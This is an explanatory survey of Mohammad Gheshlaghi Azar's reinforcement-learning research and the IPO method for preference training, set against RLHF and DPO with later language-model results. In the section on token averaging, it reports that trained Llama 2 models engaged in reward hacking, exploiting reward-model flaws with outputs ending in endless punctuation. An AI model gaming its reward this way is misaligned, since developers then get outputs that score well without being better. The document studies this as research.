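# Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and the IPO framework for learning from human preferences

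## Azar's research before 2023 and the basics of preference training

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. He is the first author of the 2023 Google DeepMind paper that introduced ΨPO, a general objective for training language models on human comparisons, and its special case Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO). Theorists already knew him for his results on how much data a learning program needs.

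Azar was born in Tehran in 1981 and studied electrical engineering, control theory and artificial intelligence there. In 2008 he joined Bert Kappen's group at Radboud University in Nijmegen, where he defended his doctoral thesis, *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning* (2012). During a visit to the French institute INRIA in 2011, he worked with Rémi Munos, later a co-author on many of his papers. He then did postdoctoral research, first at Carnegie Mellon University. He worked at DeepMind from 2016 to 2023 and then moved to Cohere, where he worked on SRPO, a successor to IPO. He was still at Cohere in September 2025. He says his ultimate goal is to build "super-intelligent AI" that can solve problems people struggle with, such as the origin of the universe or a cure for cancer. He seems to have published nothing on the risks of such a system, though this doesn't show what he thinks of them.

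### A penalty for changing the policy

Azar opens the thesis with a mobile robot exploring a world without a map. At each step the robot is in a state x, takes an action a and receives a reward r(x,a), which may be negative, as when the robot hits an obstacle. Its policy π gives the probability π(a|x) of taking action a in state x. The value of a state is the sum of rewards the robot can expect from there on, with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Rewards much more than 1/(1−γ) steps ahead hardly count, so theorists call that number the effective horizon. When γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

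The value of an action, Q(x,a), is the same sum when the robot first takes action a in state x and then follows its policy, and Q* is the value under the best possible policy. With full knowledge of the world, one can compute Q* by value iteration, which repeatedly sets every action's value to its reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state until the values stop changing. A learner has only samples and approximations, so each round adds new error.

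Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, started from a different place. They charged the learner for leaving a baseline policy π₀. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL penalty:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a|x) · log[ π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ]

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. If the baseline gives two actions a probability of one half each, a shift to 90% and 10% costs 0.37, and full commitment to one action costs 0.69. The learner maximises its discounted reward minus 1/η times this penalty, where η is a positive constant. That problem has an exact solution:

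π(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp( η[ r(x,a) + γ·E V(x′) ] ) / Z(x)

Here E V(x′) is the expected value of the next state under the penalised objective, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each action's baseline probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's expected return. The optimal policy in preference training, described below, has the same formula with different symbols.

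The penalised optimum was only a stepping stone, because the baseline may be poor. Azar and colleagues made the new policy the next baseline, repeated the step, and then folded the updates of policy and value into a single line:

Ψₖ₊₁(x,a) = Ψₖ(x,a) + r(x,a) + γ·E[MΨₖ(x′)] − MΨₖ(x)

Ψₖ(x,a) is a running score for action a in round k, and is unrelated to the Ψ of the 2023 paper. The policy πₖ picks actions with probability proportional to exp(ηΨₖ), and M averages the scores in a state under that policy. Once the averages have settled, the best action's score stops changing, while every other action's score drops each round by the amount the action falls short of the best. Those scores therefore fall without limit, and the probabilities of those actions go to zero.

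The update is useful because it keeps the old score as part of the new one. Value iteration overwrites its estimates, so one bad batch of samples can spoil everything learned up to then. Its long-run loss is at most 2γ/(1−γ)² times the largest error that keeps recurring, and at γ = 0.995 that factor is 79,600. In dynamic policy programming, the scores contain a sum of all past errors, and the bound multiplies the same factor by the size of their *average*. If the errors are independent noise with mean zero, the average tends to zero and the policy becomes optimal, whereas the bound for value iteration does not shrink. Without any errors, however, value iteration converges exponentially fast, while the guarantee for dynamic policy programming improves only as 1/k after k rounds.

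The experiments used γ = 0.995 and three problems of roughly 2,500 states each. On a chain of states, after 30 seconds of computing, a sampled version of the method was off by 0.05 on average over 50 runs. Q-learning, the standard method that updates action values directly from samples, was off by 4.08 with its best setting and by 138 with its worst. Value iteration on an estimated model was off by 16.6. Azar and colleagues fixed the computing time as well as the supply of samples, which favours methods with rounds that take little computing, so the gap with value iteration in particular is partly due to speed.

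The spread between 4.08 and 138 comes from the step size, and it points to the weakness that Azar took up next. Write BₖQ for a one-sample estimate of an action's value: the reward, plus γ times the best value that the table Q holds for the sampled next state. Q-learning moves its table a fraction α towards that estimate, and α must shrink over time so that noise averages out. One can split the move into two parts:

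Qₖ₊₁ = Qₖ + α(BₖQₖ₋₁ − Qₖ) + α(BₖQₖ − BₖQₖ₋₁)

In *Speedy Q-Learning* (2011), Azar, Munos and colleagues replaced the last α with 1−α. The last bracket compares two successive tables on the same sample, so its noise shrinks as the tables get closer, and the learner can take almost the whole step. The method must store two previous estimates instead of one, but its error falls as 1/√k. For n state–action pairs, it needs on the order of log(n)/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) rounds to bring every value within ε of the truth with high probability. This bound depends better on both ε and the horizon than the best earlier result for Q-learning.

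### How much data learning needs

Could any method do better than that fourth power? Suppose a simulator returns a random next state for whatever state and action the learner names. Theorists call this a generative model. It takes away the difficulty of reaching distant states and leaves a purely statistical question. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied the plainest approach to it: estimate the transition probabilities from samples of every pair, then run value iteration as if the estimates were true. With S states, A actions and a permitted failure probability δ, the number of samples that suffices to estimate Q* to within ε is of order

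SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

The bound includes the factor SA because every state–action pair needs its own samples. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The requirement also grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ), so moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by a thousand, compared with ten thousand under the fourth power in earlier analyses. The variance of the total discounted reward obeys an equation much like the one for value, and this limits the sum of the step-by-step variances. The limit is tighter than the one obtained by assuming that the value of the next state can vary over its whole range at every step. Bernstein's inequality bounds the error of an average using the variance of its terms, so the tighter limit removes one factor of 1/(1−γ).

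Azar and colleagues also stated a lower bound of the same order for every algorithm, using a class of deliberately hard problems. The best earlier lower bound grew only with the square of the horizon. Together, the upper and lower bounds would settle the question up to a constant factor.

Later work has tightened the upper bound and found fault with the proof of the lower one. Accurate value estimates do not by themselves guarantee a good policy, and for policies the 2013 journal version covered only errors below about 1/√((1−γ)S). With 10,000 states and γ = 0.99, that limit is 0.1, while values can be as high as 100. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) was the first to cover the full range of errors, up to logarithmic factors, but it modified the method, for example by adding small random amounts to the rewards. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek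 and Chen, 2026) covers the full range for the unmodified method, with the logarithm in its sharpest form, log(SA/δ).

Zurek and Chen describe the gaps in the 2013 proof of the lower bound in an appendix. The proof assumes that an estimate for one state–action pair need only use samples from that pair, but in the hard problems as stated, the pairs share a hidden parameter, so samples from one pair give information about others. It also treats certain errors as independent once the sample counts are known, which can fail when a learner chooses its samples based on earlier ones. Zurek and Chen prove a new lower bound, partly using ideas from the 2013 paper, for learners that fix their sampling in advance and want a good policy. This bound matches their upper bound up to a constant. For learners that adapt their sampling, a 2020 bound by Feng and colleagues has the same cubic dependence on 1/(1−γ)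 but a weaker logarithmic factor, log(1/δ). The order SA/((1−γ)³ε²) therefore still holds, but the exact logarithmic factor remains unproved for adaptive learners.

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) studies the harder setting in which a learner, such as a robot, cannot sample any state it chooses. It has to reach each state by acting, and it forgoes reward while it explores. Learning takes place in episodes of H steps each, with T steps in all. The measure of performance is regret, the total reward the learner loses over all episodes compared with the best policy. The paper's algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus is large for actions that have been tried only a few times and shrinks with more trials, so an action that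 looks good only because of its bonus soon loses that advantage.

For long enough runs the regret of UCBVI is of order √(HSAT), up to logarithms. The best previous bound, for an algorithm named UCRL2, was HS√(AT), and √(HSAT) was already the established lower bound. The gain has two parts:

- UCRL2 keeps a confidence region for the transition probabilities, which are S numbers for every state–action pair. UCBVI keeps an interval for one number, the expected value of the next state, and this turns the factor S into √S.
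- The simpler version of UCBVI uses a bonus proportional to H/√N after N trials, as if the next state's value could lie anywhere between 0 and H. The full version puts the observed spread of those values in the place of H. The variance argument from 2012 then turns H into √H.

For 100 states and episodes of ten steps, the new bound is lower by a factor of about 32. But it applies only to runs of at least H³S³A steps, which is four billion for the same problem with four actions. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this requirement a burn-in cost and notes that the data available in practice may fall far short of it. That paper's algorithm, MVP, reaches the optimal order without it. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) teach UCBVI first and then MVP as an improvement on it. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026)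 also removes the logarithmic factors, at least for long runs, with a variant of UCBVI whose expected regret is of order √(H³SAK) over K episodes. This bound is for problems whose transition probabilities may change from step to step within an episode, so it isn't directly comparable with √(HSAT).

### Deep learning at DeepMind

Tables of states are useless for a video game, where almost every screen is new. Much of Azar's work at DeepMind used neural networks in place of these tables, and he did it in large teams. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists him second of 13 authors on *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2018), ninth of ten on *Rainbow* (2018), and tenth of 14 on *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020), or BYOL. He therefore has less personal claim to these three methods than to dynamic policy programming, which he developed as a doctoral student with two colleagues.

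Noisy Networks replace UCBVI's bonus with randomness inside the network. Each weight in the affected layers becomes w + s·z, where z is a random draw and training adjusts both w and s. The noise makes the program try different actions, and training can lower s where trying them no longer helps. On 57 Atari games, the change raised the median score of DQN, DeepMind's standard game-playing network at the time, from 83% to 123% of a human tester's.

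*Rainbow* combined noisy layers with five other improvements to DQN: a correction for overestimated values (double Q-learning), more frequent replay of surprising experiences (prioritised replay), separate estimates for states and actions (duelling networks), rewards summed over several steps, and predictions of the whole distribution of returns instead of its mean. The combination reached a median of 223% on the same games. When components were removed one at a time, the median fell most without prioritised replay or multi-step rewards and hardly changed without double Q-learning or duelling networks.

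BYOL learns to represent images without labels or rewards. Two networks receive differently cropped and coloured versions of one picture, and the first learns to predict the output of the second. The second is not trained directly. Its weights are a slow moving average of the first network's weights. In practice the networks did not collapse to a constant output, even though that would be trivially easy to predict. BYOL avoided this without the contrasting pairs of unrelated pictures that rival methods relied on. A simple classifier on top of the frozen features reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, which was close to what full supervision gave in 2020. Azar and colleagues also applied the idea to graphs and, in *BYOL-Explore* (2022), to exploration, where the prediction error serves as a reward for visiting unfamiliar places.

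### Preference training as it stood in 2023

Unlike an Atari game, a conversation has no built-in score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the field to such hard-to-specify problems, in which people can recognise a good result more easily than they can define one. Developers therefore ask raters to compare answers. The prompt x serves as the state and a whole answer y as the action. A sampling policy μ, often an earlier version of the model, produces two answers, and a rater marks one as the winner, y₊, and the other as the loser, y₋. The preference probability p(y ≻ y′|x) is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y′.

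The Bradley–Terry model ties these probabilities to scores. It assumes that each answer has a score r(x,y) and that only the difference counts:

p(y ≻ y′|x) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already follow instructions, the reference policy πref, and has two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model r to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. In the second, they train the policy to maximise

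E[ r(x,y) ] − τ · KL(π‖πref)

where τ sets the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, where the reward model has seen data and its scores deserve some trust. The optimum is π(y|x) = πref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/τ)/Z(x), which is the formula from dynamic policy programming for a single step, with τ for 1/η. In RLHF, though, the baseline stays fixed.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read that formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives r(x,y) = τ·log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] + τ·log Z(x). In the difference between two answers to the same prompt the awkward term with Z(x) cancels, and what is left can go straight into the Bradley–Terry model. The result is the DPO loss, an average over the comparisons:

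L = −E log σ( τ·log[π(y₊|x)/πref(y₊|x)] − τ·log[π(y₋|x)/πref(y₋|x)] )

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. The method needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

DPO in this form is an offline method, meaning that the set of comparisons is fixed before training starts. Online training compares answers from the current model, so the data change as the model changes. RLHF is partly online, because its second stage generates new answers from the current model but scores them with a reward model that developers usually trained on older answers.

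## The 2023 paper: why DPO can ignore its reference model, and how IPO prevents it

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that on some quite ordinary data, no value of τ in the DPO loss keeps the trained model near its starting point. A developer might expect a large τ to do so, because the loss contains both τ and the reference policy.

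Azar and his coauthors start from two approximations in RLHF. The first replaces comparisons between answers with a score for each answer. The second assumes that a reward model fitted to the collected answers will also correctly judge the new answers that the policy produces during training. DPO avoids the second approximation because it has no reward model, but it keeps the first because it relies on the Bradley–Terry model.

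That model can't fit some preferences even when the majority ranking is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that suitable scores exist exactly when the log-odds of the preferences, log(p/(1−p)), sum to zero around every triangle of answers. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. Any scores that fit these two figures imply that 94% prefer A to C. If the real figure is 80%, the majority still ranks A above B above C, but no scores reproduce all three figures. A larger network can't fix this, because the problem lies in the preferences themselves.

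### One objective for RLHF and DPO

Azar and colleagues wrote the objective in terms of preference probabilities instead of scores. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, ΨPO is the problem

maximise E[ Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) ] − τ · KL(π‖πref), with y from π and y′ from μ

Here Ψ is any non-decreasing function of a probability. The trained policy supplies the answer y, and the sampling policy μ supplies its opponent y′. Let g(y) be the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over opponents. The problem then has the same form as the second stage of RLHF, with g in the place of the reward, and its solution has the same form too:

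π*(y) = πref(y) · exp( g(y)/τ ) / Z

Setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)), the log-odds, recovers RLHF when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The log-odds of p(y ≻ y′) are then the score difference r(y) − r(y′), so averaging over opponents gives g(y) = r(y) minus a constant, which Z absorbs. The optimum is therefore the one that RLHF reaches with the true scores, and DPO shares it. An appendix to the paper shows that DPO and RLHF agree with each other even when the Bradley–Terry model fails, as long as some finite scores minimise the reward model's loss.

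The log-odds curve is very steep near 0 and 1, so raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% increases the objective as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Azar and colleagues note that this may be undesirable.

### When a preference is certain

If every rater prefers y to y′, the preference probability is 1 and its log-odds are infinite. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the scores of y and y′ must then be infinite too. Dividing that gap by τ leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy gives y′ probability zero for every τ.

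The DPO loss shows the same thing from the side of training. Write h for the change in the log-ratio of two answers relative to the reference policy:

h(y,y′) = log[ π(y)/π(y′) ] − log[ πref(y)/πref(y′) ]

When h is zero, the two answers have the same relative odds as before training. Each comparison that y₊ won adds −log σ(τ·h(y₊,y₋)) to the DPO loss. This term keeps falling as h rises, so with only one comparison, no finite h minimizes the loss. Changing τ only rescales h and does not create a finite minimum.

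Even when raters would disagree about a pair of answers, the few labels collected for it are often unanimous. Suppose the true probability that a rater prefers the better answer is 0.8. A single comparison always yields an estimate of 0 or 1. Three comparisons all favour the better answer with probability 0.51, and five do so with probability 0.33. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, note that practical datasets often hold one label per pair of answers, or a few at most, while the policy may have billions of parameters. They also found that if no answer appears in more than one comparison and each has its own free parameter, any policy that gives all the losers zero probability and all the winners some positive probability minimises the DPO loss. Such a policy may put nearly all its probability on answers that no rater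 ever saw. In their account, τ can slow the approach to this solution but cannot change the solution itself.

RLHF should have the same problem, since it shares an optimum with DPO. Azar and colleagues attribute its better record to the reward model underfitting in practice. With labels of 0 and 1, the ideal scores would be infinite, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. The KL penalty in the second stage can then still constrain the policy. DPO skips the reward model and loses this accidental protection. The explanation fits the mathematics, since the methods can differ only where the fit is imperfect or no finite optimum exists, but the paper includes no RLHF run that would test it. Azar and colleagues also acknowledge that DPO users can stop training early, which limits the overfitting without changing the optimum.

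### Deriving IPO

The remedy is a bounded Ψ, and Azar and colleagues chose the simplest one, the identity Ψ(q) = q. The policy then maximises its probability of beating an answer from μ, minus the KL penalty. The reward g(y) becomes p(y ≻ μ), the average probability that a rater prefers y to an answer from μ. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so h cannot exceed 1/τ in the optimal policy. At τ = 1, for example, the odds between two answers can shift by a factor of at most 2.7.

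One could optimise this objective with reinforcement learning, after estimating p(y ≻ μ) for every answer. Azar and colleagues wanted a loss that works directly on comparisons, as DPO's does. Comparing the optimal probabilities of two answers again cancels Z and leaves one equation for each pair:

h(y,y′) = [ p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) ] / τ

A policy that satisfies all these equations is optimal. The next step turns them into a single loss, the average squared error over pairs drawn from μ:

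L(π) = E[ ( h(y,y′) − [ p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) ]/τ )² ]

The two probabilities in it remain unknown. What the developer has is a label I(y,y′), equal to 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues replace the whole difference of probabilities by that label:

E[ ( h(y,y′) − I(y,y′)/τ )² ]

The substitution works over all pairs, even though the label's average for any one pair is p(y ≻ y′), which generally differs from p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ). It works because h is a term for y minus the same kind of term for y′. Expanding the square multiplies the term for y by the labels of y against all its opponents, and these labels average to p(y ≻ μ). The same happens for y′. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant that does not depend on the policy. The proof requires both answers to be drawn independently from the same μ.

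Finally, every comparison counts twice, once as (y₊,y₋) with label 1 and once as (y₋,y₊) with label 0. The first copy pulls h(y₊,y₋) towards 1/τ and the second pulls it towards 0. Half the sum of the two squares equals, up to a constant, the squared distance from the midpoint, and this gives the IPO loss:

L = E[ ( h(y₊,y₋) − 1/(2τ) )² ]

So IPO raises the winner's odds against the loser until h reaches 1/(2τ), and beyond that the loss rises again. At τ = 1 the target multiplies the odds by 1.6, and at τ = 0.1 by 148. The version in the conference proceedings (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the square by an additional factor of τ, which changes the size of the training steps but not the location of the minimum. Other papers scale τ differently. For example, Fisch and colleagues write the target as 1/τ, so their τ is twice the one used here.

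*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a paper by several of the same researchers, gives a shorter derivation of IPO. It treats a comparison as a classification problem in which the difference of two scores predicts the winner. Fitting the scores with the logistic loss and then substituting the policy for the scores gives DPO. Doing the same with a squared loss gives IPO, and the best-fitting score of an answer is then p(y ≻ μ), up to scale and a constant. This holds for any preferences, including cyclic ones. IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption but still reduces each answer to one number, its average win rate, so like the Bradley–Terry model it can't represent a cycle.

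### Uniqueness and its condition

Theorem 2 of the paper states that the averaged loss L(π) has exactly one minimum, local or global, and that this minimum is the optimal policy π*. The proof describes the policy by one unconstrained number per answer, its logit. As a function of the logits, the loss is a bowl-shaped sum of squares, flat only in the direction that adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged. A language model shares its weights among all answers, so its training problem isn't bowl-shaped in the weights, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find π*. The target π* is still explicit, whereas for DPO, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that the optimum in general has no closed formula, only an implicit condition.

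The theorem requires μ and πref to give positive probability to the same answers. An appendix gives an example where they don't, with three possible answers, a uniform reference policy, and a μ that produces only the first two. Minimizing the loss fixes the ratio between the policy's probabilities for those two answers but doesn't constrain the probability of the third. A policy that gives the third answer 99% has the same loss as one that gives it 1%, provided both have the right ratio between the other two.

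Any finite dataset misses nearly all the answers a language model could write, so Azar and colleagues go too far in claiming that IPO always pulls its solution towards the reference policy. The loss controls only the ratio within each pair that raters compared, and both answers in a pair can lose probability together. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives counterexamples for both DPO and IPO in which the KL divergence from the reference policy has no upper limit, because the penalty acts only on the data.

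*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives a single bound on the distance between the learned policy and the best attainable one, which worsens both with poor coverage and as the loss loses curvature. The logistic loss has a second derivative of 0.25 at a score gap of zero and about 0.00005 at a gap of ten, so it hardly distinguishes a large gap from a huge one. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues credit the IPO paper with identifying this problem correctly, but point out that it analysed only a simple example and left out the role of coverage. They also note that the squared loss corresponds to a model in which the preference probability rises linearly with the score difference, which is less realistic than the Bradley–Terry curve.

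### An example with two answers

The simple example has two answers, y₁ and y₂, with πref and μ both uniform, and every rater prefers y₁. When y₁ is compared with an answer drawn from μ, half the time that answer is also y₁, which counts as a tie. So p(y₁ ≻ μ) = ½·½ + ½·1 = 0.75, and similarly p(y₂ ≻ μ) = 0.25. The difference is 0.5, so IPO gives y₁ the probability σ(0.5/τ), while DPO gives it probability 1 whatever τ is.

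If only 80% of raters prefer y₁, the averages become 0.65 and 0.35, and IPO gives σ(0.3/τ). The sampled loss gives the same result: at τ = 1, four in five comparisons pull h towards 0.5 and the fifth pulls it towards −0.5, for an average of 0.3. With enough data to learn the true probability, DPO gives σ(1.39/τ), where 1.39 is the log-odds of 0.8.

| Probability of y₁ | IPO, certain preference | DPO, certain preference | IPO, true probability 0.8 | DPO, true probability 0.8 |
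|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 10 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| τ = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |

The last column shows that DPO does respond to τ when the data reflect the raters' disagreement. It stops responding when every label favours the same answer, whether or not the raters really are unanimous. Suppose a developer has a single label in favour of y₁, while the true probability that raters prefer it is 0.8. At τ = 1, treating that label as certain raises the probability DPO's policy gives y₁ from 0.80 to 1, and IPO's from 0.57 to 0.62. IPO's error is smaller, but it also reacts weakly to a preference that really is unanimous, so a developer who wants a strong response has to lower τ.

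### The experiments

To see whether gradient training behaves as the formulas predict, Azar and colleagues trained policies with just three adjustable numbers, one for each of the actions a, b and c. They ran each setting for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. The first dataset contains each pair once, in a consistent order: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. DPO put all the probability on a at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to uniform when τ was large. The exact minimum of IPO's loss gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and gives a about 0.96 at τ = 0.1. The paper mentions but sets aside the other possible outcome, a cycle, which would not have distinguished the two methods because both losses are then lowest at the reference policy.

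Fisch and colleagues found that adding the third comparison, in which a beats c, shrinks the gap h that IPO sets between a and c from 1/τ to 2/(3τ), even though the comparison is further evidence for a. The ΨPO formula prescribes exactly 2/(3τ) for this order under uniform sampling, so the problem comes from the incomplete dataset. But real datasets are always incomplete, and the gaps add up along a chain. If raters compare each of ten ranked answers only with its neighbours, IPO places the first and the last 4.5/τ apart, well beyond the limit of 1/τ for the ideal solution.

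Another of the paper's datasets is meant to show that DPO eliminates an action that has never won, but the printed data don't match the reported result. Both the preprint and the proceedings give the set as {(a,b), (b,a)}, meaning that a beat b once and b beat a once. Action c is absent, so neither loss contains its probability and no gradient acts on its number. The two opposite results also cancel, so a policy that starts uniform should stay near one third for each action under both methods. According to the text, however, DPO ignores the reference policy on these data, and IPO gradually lowers the probability of the unobserved action as τ changes. The set is probably a misprint. The general claim does hold for other data. If b also beats c once, DPO sends c's probability to zero for every τ.

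The proceedings version adds a test with four actions. The first three beat one another in a cycle, and the fourth beats each of them with probability 0.75. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks the fourth action, while DPO picks the first because that action beats the second with probability 0.99. This difference doesn't follow from the printed table either if all pairs are sampled equally often. In that case, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank actions by their average win rate, which is 69% for the fourth and 50% for the first, so DPO should also choose the fourth. Uneven sampling could produce the reported difference, but the paper doesn't mention any.

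Two larger tests in the same version come closer to the conditions of language data. In the first, 1,000 actions are all equally good, the reference policy is uniform, and the dataset holds only 1,000 random comparisons, so many actions lose every comparison they appear in by chance. DPO drove the probabilities of such actions down to around e⁻⁵⁷, and raising τ barely helped. IPO also missed the uniform policy at low τ but came near it at high τ. The second test used 100 actions and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. Both methods approached the uniform policy as data accumulated, but IPO needed only a fraction of the comparisons that DPO did. These results are clear evidence that τ works in IPO, but weaker evidence about which method learns better, because the reference policy is the correct answer in both tests and a program that learned nothing would have scored perfectly.

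Azar and colleagues did not train a language model, leaving that to future work. They still concluded that their minimal experiments were enough to prove IPO better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. The evidence supports a narrower claim about small sets of actions and training that runs to convergence. Agarwal and colleagues note that developers who fine-tune language models commonly stop early. The bandit experiments could not measure how much of DPO's overfitting appears before that point.

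## How IPO has performed on language models

Azar and colleagues did not test IPO on language models, and the first results from others were mixed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains the training library TRL, compared DPO, IPO and KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. It ran the methods on two chat models, Zephyr and OpenHermes, at ten values of τ from 0.01 to 0.9, and scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers are graded by a stronger model. According to Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024), IPO did well with Zephyr but not with OpenHermes, and it still needed more evidence from realistic settings.

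Argilla also mentions a one-page reply in which Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, defended the method and suggested some modifications. The TRL update that added IPO, *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer*, also added conservative DPO (cDPO), a modified DPO loss that assumes a fixed share of the labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, training on a single label moves the gap h towards log(0.9/0.1)/τ, or 2.2/τ, instead of towards infinity. A developer can therefore keep the logistic loss and still have τ limit the gap.

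### Summing or averaging over tokens

The early scores for IPO also depended on how the code computed h. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A program can compute h from these sums, as the formulas of the 2023 paper imply, or it can first divide each sum by the length of the answer.

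Suppose the winner and the loser have 50 tokens each and τ is 0.1, so that IPO's target for h is 5. Training has raised the log-probability of each winning token by 0.05 and lowered that of each losing token by 0.05. The summed gap is then 50 × 0.1 = 5, which meets the target. The averaged gap is only 0.1, so training with averages continues until the gap is 5 per token, or 250 in total. For answers of n tokens, averaging with a given τ has the same minimum as summing with τ/n.

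Variation in length across the data also matters. With summing, a pair of 10-token answers has to move by 0.5 per token to reach a gap of 5, while a pair of 500-token answers has to move by only 0.01. With averaging, the required change per token is the same for both.

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, averages the log-likelihoods of a response's tokens for IPO and sums them for DPO. The *TRL documentation* gives the IPO paper as the reason for averaging. However, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, including Azar, point out in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024), a paper from Cohere, that the IPO paper didn't discuss it. The release notes in TRL's *DPO important fixes* report a correction to the IPO loss "leading to consistent results". This was probably the switch to averaging, because the code change that Grinsztajn and colleagues cite for the switch is numbered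 within the range the release covers. Scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable at the same τ.

Grinsztajn and colleagues also gave averaging a justification. They replace the reference policy's probability for each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, solve the usual KL-penalised problem from there, and then reverse the replacement. Rearranged, their solution is

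π(y) = πref(y) · exp( |y| · [ r(y)/τ − c ] )

where |y| is the number of tokens and c is a constant for the prompt. The reward now counts once per token. For IPO this loosens the limit on how far the policy can move, because the limit now applies per token. At τ = 1, the odds between two 50-token answers can change by a factor of up to e⁵⁰ instead of 2.7.

Grinsztajn and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. A reward model picked the winner of each pair and later scored the summaries that the trained models wrote. It agreed with human choices on about 72% of the validation pairs. They ran each method for two epochs (passes over the data) at five values of τ. The best τ for IPO was 0.01 with sums and 0.3 with averages, and for DPO it was 0.1 with sums and 3 with averages. They describe the difference between sums and averages as tenfold, but the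 values in their appendix differ by a factor of 30. That is close to what the τ/n rule predicts, since the generated summaries were mostly 40 to 60 tokens long and the tested values of τ were about a factor of three apart.

Each method ended with a similar reward at its best τ. The averaged versions improved more slowly at first, then briefly overtook the summed ones. The averaged versions also earned more reward at a given length over the first one and a half epochs. DPO's result depended on τ even though the labels contained no disagreement, since a reward model had chosen every winner. The bandit experiments had suggested that τ would make no difference to DPO on such data, but they ran to convergence, while the language model experiment stopped after two epochs.

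Longer training hurt IPO as well. By the end of the second epoch, all four versions were reward hacking, exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. Some outputs ended in endless punctuation, and the problem was worse with averaging. Grinsztajn and colleagues dealt with it by stopping training early, which DPO users could already do. A τ of 0.01 allows a gap of 50 between two answers, which is hardly a constraint, so the hacking doesn't contradict the theory behind IPO. It does show that the τ with the highest reward may be too low to keep the model near its reference policy. A higher τ might have prevented the hacking, though the paper doesn't report when hacking began at other settings.

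### A controlled comparison on mathematics problems

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods within a single code base, so that differences in implementation could not explain the results. Instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models generated their own preference pairs from the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Li then measured the share of 1,319 test problems that the models answered correctly. In the table, supervised fine-tuning means imitating the dataset's own solutions, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages over tokens and has no reference policy.

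| Correct answers (%) | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |

IPO's lead at the smallest size is seven test problems, which could easily be chance. Its lead at 1.5B is better supported. Li found that the program ignored the random seed when ordering the data, so supposedly separate runs were identical. After fixing this, Li retrained the 1.5B models with three seeds, and the worst IPO run (52.0%) beat the best DPO run (49.6%).

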